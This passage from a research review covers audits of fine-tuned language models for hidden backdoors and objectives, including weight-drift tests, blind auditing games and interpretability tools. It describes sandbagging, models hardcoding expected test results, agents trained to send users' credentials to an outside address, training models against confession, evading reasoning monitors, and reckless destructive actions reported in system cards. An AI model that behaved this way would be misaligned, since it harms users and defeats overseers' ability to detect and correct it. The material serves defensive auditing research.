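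In the same experiments, one model's trigger still came first in the list even though its backdoor had stopped working. This result is harder to correct for. The weights can keep a trace of training that no longer affects the model's answers, and an auditor who reported that trace as a working backdoor would be wrong.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tried a more direct comparison in *SilentCall*. They trained agents (models that can run commands on a user's computer) to send the user's credentials to an outside address once the system date reached a chosen year. They also trained a benign version of each agent on the same conversations without the poisoned half, then tested whether the poisoned agent differed more from the original model than the benign version did.

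Their measure of drift is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose 50% of the values in one of the original model's matrices lie below some number, 50.67% of the values in the suspect model's matching matrix do, and no other number gives a larger gap. The drift for that matrix is then 0.0067. Each model's overall drift is the largest drift among its matrices.

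| Model | Benign training | Poisoned training | Ratio | Ratio after equal numbers of training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

The poisoned models had twice as much data and therefore about twice as many training steps, which accounts for part of the gap. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest treating a ratio above 1.3 as suspicious. By that standard, the larger poisoned model passes the weight test when it and the benign model are trained for the same number of steps, and auditors have to rely on a separate comparison of activations. Pallakonda and colleagues trained only one benign version of each model, so nobody knows how much the drift varies between harmless runs.

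The ratio is also meaningful only if the auditor knows the suspect model's training settings and repeats them. A fixed limit on drift would not work instead, because the benign 8-billion-parameter model drifted more than four times as far as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter one. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge that a supplier can misstate the settings, but they did not test how large an error the audit can tolerate. Khilar's two false alarms suggest that a wrong learning rate alone might be enough to produce a wrong result in a similar test.

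The claims assistant's supplier says it did no training, so any difference between the deployed model and its ancestor contradicts the supplier, and an audit of drift is unnecessary. If the supplier had admitted to training on letters, the auditor could train a copy of the ancestor on similar letters and check whether the deployed model had changed more than the copy did.

### When hidden adaptations are rare

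Even a good test produces mostly false findings if few models have anything to hide. Suppose that a repository contains 1,000 fine-tuned models, ten of them with a hidden adaptation, and that a test detects 90% of adapted models and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. (These rates are illustrative, since none of the studies above measured them on released models.)

true findings = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false findings = 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

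The auditor would flag about 59 models and be right about nine of them, or 15%. A clean result would be much more reliable, because only one of the roughly 942 cleared models would have an adaptation. But 99% of the models were clean before the audit, so a clean result would lower the chance that a model has an adaptation from 1% to about 0.1%.

The same test is far more useful when there is already a reason for suspicion. If the consumer advice service had noticed that its clients were giving up on strong claims, the auditor might put the chance of a hidden adaptation at 30% before testing. A positive result would then raise it to

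(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 89%

For screening a whole repository, lowering the false alarm rate helps more than detecting the last few adapted models. At a rate of 0.5%, the nine true findings would come with about five false ones. But showing that a test's rate is this low takes many clean models. A test with a 39% false alarm rate would still have a 5% chance of raising no alarms on six clean models, so Khilar's corrected result of none in six cannot rule out even a rate that high. Ruling out a rate above 5% with the same confidence would take 59 clean models without an alarm, and ruling out a rate above 0.5% would take about 600.

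The models used for calibration should also vary in learning rate, training length and subject. Khilar would have learned nothing about the two false alarms from six hundred clean models trained in the same way.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Petrowitsch and colleagues describe their score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector, since it depends on knowing the target word. The 11 successes in 12 settings are therefore not a detection rate of 92%. The settings also overlap, because they come from six backdoored models and a second version of each.

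All the results come from one model of one size, and it is unclear whether they would hold for larger ones. Reese and colleagues report that the weight analysis methods in TrojAI worked best on small models when a set of reference models was available, and were much less effective on large, complex models. Khilar cites a detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. These methods differ from the J++ readout, so their results are a reason for caution but don't establish that the readout will fail on larger models.

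Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model once, so they did not measure how much the ranks vary between training runs. They advise readers to treat differences of a few places as ties, and by that standard the gap between seventh and fourth place in the first table is a tie. Random variation is unlikely to explain a fall from first place to 8,582nd.

Some ranks also depend on the number of lists per layer, which is 16 in the main results. With one list per layer, the J++ readout ranked "hate" 866th, so an auditor using that setting would have missed the simplest backdoor in the study. With two lists, it ranked the word second.

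The most serious limitation is that the hidden behaviour made up 20–50% of the fine-tuning examples. With a much smaller share, the whale words could disappear from the weight readout even if no one tried to hide them.

A small share of the training data may still be enough to plant a behaviour. In 161 training runs, Pallakonda and colleagues found that whether poisoning succeeded depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Their datasets were small, so they did not test this at shares of 1% or less. If the pattern holds at those shares, a behaviour could be firmly established in a model and still make up too little of its training for the weight readout to detect.

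### Combining the checks

These results support starting with both a weight readout and a comparison of activations or outputs on ordinary text, because the two methods fail in different circumstances. An auditor who investigates every model that either method flags will miss fewer adaptations than with one method alone, but will also get more false alarms. If the two tests were independent and each as accurate as the one in the earlier example, the auditor would catch 9.9 of the ten adapted models on average and wrongly flag about 97 of the other 990.

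Requiring both methods to raise an alarm would reduce the false findings to two or three, but it would miss adaptations that only one method can detect, such as the whale model in variants A and B. The estimate of two or three also assumes that the two methods make unrelated mistakes. For the fully fine-tuned control that always refuses harmful requests, a refusal word came 44th in the weight readout and fifth in the output comparison, so both methods could have misled the auditor about the same harmless model.

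It is better to investigate when either method raises an alarm, then confirm the alarm with a different kind of test. The auditor can run both methods on clean fine-tunes of the same reference model and discard any words that also appear there. The remaining words suggest prompts to give both the suspect model and the reference model, so that their answers can be compared. If this test confirmed 80% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones, the roughly 107 alarms would be reduced to about eight true findings and one false one. It can also catch fabricated reports from an interpreter model.

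An auditor who never finds a behaviour's trigger can't confirm the behaviour through conversation, though sampling at a high temperature sometimes helps. At a temperature of 2.0, the *SilentCall* agents made the malicious call on 2–4% of prompts without the trigger, while the benign versions never made it in 12,000 attempts at temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0. But Pallakonda and colleagues knew which command to look for, which an auditor usually would not.

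Any remaining suspicion has to be followed up while the model is in use. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each command before an agent runs it. In their test, it caught every malicious call, all of which used the same command, and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. Reese and colleagues also recommend continuous monitoring, as well as checking where a model came from, because no single safeguard is sufficient. The claims assistant runs no commands, but the advice service could run a sample of the same claims through the reference model every month and investigate any consistent difference between the two models' answers.

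## How audits perform in blind tests and on released models

In most of the experiments described so far, the experimenters knew what they were looking for. A blind test is closer to a real audit, because the auditors have to decide where to look, which results to believe and when they have enough evidence.

### Human teams against hidden behaviours

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model sought high scores from reward models, much like the Llama model with 52 reward-model biases, and they had trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three found the objective. Sparse autoencoders were among their tools, and according to Szablewski and colleagues, teams identified the objective by examining which features were active.

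Another technique from that study, user persona sampling, needs no access to the model's internals. The auditor ends the prompt with the marker that normally opens a user's turn, so the model writes the next user message instead of an answer. A model that has learned to withhold information from its answers may still reveal it in these user messages.

Three successes out of four is encouraging, but the game involved a single model, and the result does not show how much interpretability contributed.

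Auditors did much worse in a later game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied deliberate underperformance on tests, which could make a dangerous model look safe. One team trained five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless. The password had to raise the score on at least one test by ten percentage points, to prove that the model still had the ability. To confuse the auditors, the team could also give any model an odd but irrelevant habit, such as overusing double negatives.

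The auditors, a team of three or four people, received the five models, their test results and a weaker model that they knew to be harmless. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours and could not train the models or use gradients. They flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two underperformers, so they classified only one of the five correctly. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models, and they classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would give 2.5 correct answers on average.

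The auditors could not identify the underperformers by reading their answers, because these models had learned to imitate a real weaker model and their mistakes looked genuine. Linear probes trained to recognise deception did better, and correctly flagged one of the underperformers on many tests. However, double negatives also triggered the probes, and the auditors could not reliably tell real signals from false ones.

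Fine-tuning was the most useful method. Training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore an underperforming model's full ability. But the same training also improved some of the harmless models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been underperforming. Removing the behaviour was easier than detecting it, and the advice service might likewise be able to train the harsh grading out of its assistant without establishing that the supplier had put it there.

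After the game, sparse autoencoders and a different kind of probe also looked promising, but by then the researchers knew which models were which. Taylor and colleagues could not estimate detection rates because the study had one team of auditors and ten models, five of them from a practice round.

### A test that can be repeated

A team can play the same blind auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. AuditBench avoids this problem by using an investigator agent that starts fresh in every run.

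Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of the 14 behaviours into four models, one for each combination of training data (documents or transcripts) and method of training against confession (supervised training or Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, KTO). To train against confession, they extracted confessions with an automated attacker, then had another language model remove anything revealing from those answers. Supervised training teaches the model to imitate the cleaned answers. KTO also makes the original confessions less likely, and it produced models that were harder to audit.

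The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the suspect model, and it gets at most one further tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, it has to make ten guesses, and the run succeeds if any of them is right. Each tool's score comes from 896 runs, 16 on each of the 56 models.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
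| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated behavioural auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the suspect model continues text without chat formatting. In prefilling, the auditor chooses the first words of the model's answer. The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results. The best score is close to the 59% that introspection adapters achieved in their developers' test.

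Text completion leads the other tools because of its results on the document-trained models, where it succeeded in 83–87% of runs. A plausible reason is that continuing raw text resembles how those models were trained. The claims assistant was trained on claims and grades, so text completion will probably be less useful for auditing it.

Five of the tools used the model's internals: a logit lens, a sparse dictionary, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. As a group, they helped on only one of the four kinds of model. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with supervised training against confession. On transcript-trained models with the same supervised training, the rate stayed at about 34%. On KTO models, the agent did worse with these tools than with chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points after document training and 3.8 after transcript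 training. Every method did poorly on the transcript-trained KTO models, where no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

These results are discouraging for an auditor who has only the suspect model. They are weaker evidence about audits with a reference model, because none of the five tools compared the suspect model with a reference. The dictionary also came from the original Llama model, so it could miss new concepts. The Activation Difference Lens gave agents a much clearer advantage in its developers' tests, but those tests used a reference model and mostly narrower training.

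### Why useful evidence may not help the agent

One document-trained model argues against AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs using chat alone. It succeeded in eight with the sparse dictionary, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy, and in 14 with activation oracles. However, it succeeded in 15 when prefilling with a helper, which doesn't use the model's internals. This model was also one of 12 on which Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools.

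In other cases, a tool found relevant evidence but the agent still failed. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper model, the agent never used it. When it could prefill the audited model's response, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have produced anyway. Helper models improved results so much because they generated varied prompts without relying on the agent's judgement.

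A tool can also distract the agent from an approach that would have worked. Petri holds many test conversations with a model and summarises them. Agents that read these summaries questioned the suspect model about a third as often as agents without them, and many of their questions followed up ideas from the summaries. With the summaries, success rose from 17 to 41 of 64 runs on models that defer to users who are wrong, but fell from 60 to 37 on models that withhold information to protect animals. Steering models towards honesty caused a different problem. They often confessed to misconduct they had never learned, which the agent then investigated.

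An agent that notices the right evidence must still think of the right explanation. When a programming problem is impossible, one model writes the expected test results directly into its code. The dictionary returned features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are closely related to that behavior, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for it. An auditor who saw "deductible" and "adjuster" in a token readout could make the same mistake by asking the claims assistant to explain deductibles but never to assess a claim.

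A more capable agent might do better than Claude Haiku 4.5, but its results would still depend on how the audit is set up. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, varied the background material they gave to auditors in Petri. In these purely behavioural audits, the auditor, either GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.5, invented coding tasks that might lead another model to cheat, and a panel of judges scored the cheating from 1 to 10.

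Slater and colleagues gave the auditor some real code for inspiration, which other researchers had found made tests more realistic. This lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing of auditor and target, and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. When they instead gave the auditor records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, the score rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of this increase came from a short description of the benchmark that accompanied the records, and the increase did not recur when they framed the same behaviour differently. The target models had not changed, so two audits can reach different conclusions about the same weights because of what the auditor read beforehand.

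### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

Even a tool that does well on AuditBench may fail on the claims assistant, because the supplier may have trained the assistant in a way the benchmark doesn't cover. The 61 models that Szablewski and colleagues built show how much the training method matters. They include the models that mention submarines, along with others that have false beliefs about baking cakes or a preference for Italian food.

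The researchers used document training, transcript training and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They used each with and without unrelated data, for six methods in total. In a seventh, they repeated an open model's original preference training with the quirk blended into its data, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in ordinary post-training. They also trained 96 "student" models, each to imitate the answers of a "teacher" model that already had a quirk and started from a different base model.

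Although the versions of each quirk were about equally strong, activation oracles were far more accurate on some than on others.

| How the model acquired its quirk | Average accuracy with an activation oracle |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Blended into the original preference training | 10.8% |
| Imitating a transcript-trained teacher | 28.9% |
| Imitating a document-trained teacher | 21.7% |
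| Imitating a DPO-trained teacher | 5.6% |
| Imitating any trained teacher | 16.3% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the data used to plant behaviours often have an unnatural style, which makes the training easier to detect. A student model learns the quirk from answers in its teacher's ordinary style, so its training data lack this trace. An activation oracle might therefore reveal much less if the supplier had built a claims grader and then trained the assistant on the grader's letters.

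Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons, the oracle's accuracy clearly fell in two, clearly rose in two and hardly changed in four. This conflicts with the earlier finding that ordinary text removes most of the trace from activation differences. The conflict may be partly because the added text sometimes weakened the behaviour itself in the earlier study, while Szablewski and colleagues compared models with equally strong quirks.

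Submarine models were also harder to interpret when trained on newly generated text than when trained on adapted existing data. Changing the order of the training examples made little difference to the results for the baking models, so random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the large gaps.

The oracle and the logit lens generally did better when applied to the difference between the suspect model and a reference model, though the ranking of training methods also changed. Sparse autoencoders gave little valid signal. These results suggest that finding the right ancestor before an audit is worth the effort.

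All the models have only about a billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not apply to a commercial assistant. But nothing suggests that larger models are free of the problem, so an auditor should still be wary of success rates from models trained in only one way.

### Recovering a decision rule

The models in *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) are closer to the claims assistant because they learned to make decisions from the facts of a case. They are 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, trained to follow hidden rules. In one task, the prompt lists ten facts about a car, such as its brand, colour and horsepower, and the model decides whether to buy it. The rule depends on one to four of these facts.

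Some models also learned to give the true reason for each decision, some learned to give a false reason based on irrelevant facts, and some were not trained to explain their decisions. These differences matter because a tool can seem to reveal a hidden rule when asking the model would have worked as well.

An agent received ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten cases. It wrote down what it thought the rule was, and another language model used this to predict the suspect's decisions on 90 new cases. Zhong and colleagues show that, even with the best possible use of the evidence, the improvement from a tool satisfies

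gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I)

Here I is the information, measured in nats, that the tool adds about the model's decision beyond what the ten decisions, the model's explanation and the new case already provide. If the explanation already reveals the rule, I is zero and no tool can improve accuracy. If the tool adds 0.02 nats, accuracy can rise by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points.

Asking the models for their reasons worked at least as well as any tool when the reasons they gave were true. When the reasons were false or missing, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by three to five points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. An automated search through 78 further experiments found only modest improvements on the gradient-based methods.

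The gradient methods estimate how strongly each fact affects the decision. The other tools' outputs mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt and their values, whether or not the rule used them. For the claims assistant, a readout of "police report" might likewise mean only that the claim mentions one. Using a gradient or removing the report from the claim would be a better way to test whether the report affects the grade.

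*Pando*'s rules are much simpler than a commercial grading policy, and its main comparison includes no tool that subtracts a reference model. Its results still give auditors reason to doubt that they can read a grading rule directly from a list of tokens or features.

### Whether the test models are realistic

Some of these failures may be due to the test models. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that researchers usually check whether a planted behaviour works but not whether training has damaged the rest of the model. Their own checks also cover the model's general knowledge, the quality of its conversation, and whether its reasoning and activations still resemble the original model's.

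In a sample of 80 *Pando* models, the quality of conversation had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and a measure of how natural their reasoning looked had fallen to 47%. Wang and colleagues retrained these models with DPO and repeated the audits. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered the most general ability. In 19 of the models built by Szablewski and colleagues, it also worked better on those with more general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). The original tests may therefore have underestimated the logit lens, although a correlation doesn't establish that damage to the models caused its failures.

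Wang and colleagues then built test models by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give biased answers to medical questions. One version favours a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, another aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third low doses for Asian patients. They supervised only the final answer choice during training, so any written reasoning came from the original model.

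An investigator agent audited 163 of these models, starting with ten biased answers from each. It found racial bias most easily and age bias least easily. All three white-box tools helped with racial bias, but steering towards honesty made the agent worse at finding age bias. Without these tools, the agent tended to succeed more often when the model mentioned the bias more often in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). An auditor should therefore ask the claims assistant to explain its grades, even though the explanation may be false.

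The Activation Difference Lens also performed poorly on versions of these models trained without added chat data, where almost none of the tokens it decoded were related to the planted bias. This may be because training only on the choice of answer doesn't reward a model for making medical words more likely in every context. If the supplier trained the claims assistant only to output a grade, the activation difference might contain little insurance vocabulary for the same reason.

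Wang and colleagues recommend making test models more realistic by moving the trained weights back towards the original ones:

W_new = (1 − q)W_ref + qW_trained

This multiplies the whole weight difference by q. With q = 0.8, one model with an age bias showed it about as often as before, while its medical accuracy and reasoning moved closer to the original model's. A supplier could do the same to make an adaptation less conspicuous. But multiplying ΔW by 0.8 shrinks its singular values without changing its singular directions, so a token readout from those directions would contain the same words.

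### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied existing models without planting behaviours in them. They ran the models on prompts that came mostly from real users, looked for unexpected answers and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 when the function's inputs were named "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min".

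They then gave another language model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15. In some runs, the model could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary sentences.

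None of these tools improved the predictions. This held for both of Karvonen and colleagues' main target models and for predictors from three developers, and an overnight search for better prompts and settings did not change it. The tools usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour in question. However, among the edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language descriptions presented the feature as the cause in only 0.6% of cases. Helpful hints sometimes led the predictor to the right answer, but misleading ones cancelled out the benefit.

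The result applies less directly to the search for a hidden adaptation. The test begins after someone has noticed the behaviour, so it does not measure whether a tool can find behaviour that nobody suspected. It also excludes steering and activation patching, since these experiments could nearly reveal the answer.

### Developers' audits of their own models

Developers have also started to use interpretability on commercial models, partly because reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough. OpenAI reports that models in its GPT-6 Astra class could evade monitors that read this reasoning, mainly when tests instructed them to. It concludes that auditors also need other techniques.

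Anthropic describes its use of such techniques in system cards, its public reports on its models' abilities and risks. For Claude Opus 4.6, it experimented with activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which map how features influence each other and the output. It used these methods alongside behavioural tests for problems such as sabotage and cheating.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to estimate which features affected the model's behaviour. The features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "rootkit/backdoor".

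In the June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Such awareness would suggest to an auditor that the actions are not innocent mistakes. But the evidence for it is indirect, because a feature related to wrongdoing might also be active when the model is processing a prohibited command or a warning in the prompt. To rule this out, an auditor would have to compare the feature's activity in similar situations where the action is allowed, and test whether suppressing the feature changes what the model does.

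These audits also differ from the claims audit in that Anthropic trained the models itself. It has their earlier versions and training data and can look for unintended effects of its own work, whereas an outside auditor is trying to discover what the supplier left out.

Outsiders can download the AuditBench models and rerun the tests, but they would need special access to do the same with Claude, because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, which summarises the underperformance game, notes that the most promising methods require deeper access than external evaluators often get.

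Access would let an evaluator repeat the measurements, but nobody has a verified list of a commercial model's hidden behaviours to check the results against. A developer could partly make up for this by planting known behaviours in copies of its released model, then publishing how many of those behaviours a blind team finds and how often the team flags unmodified copies.
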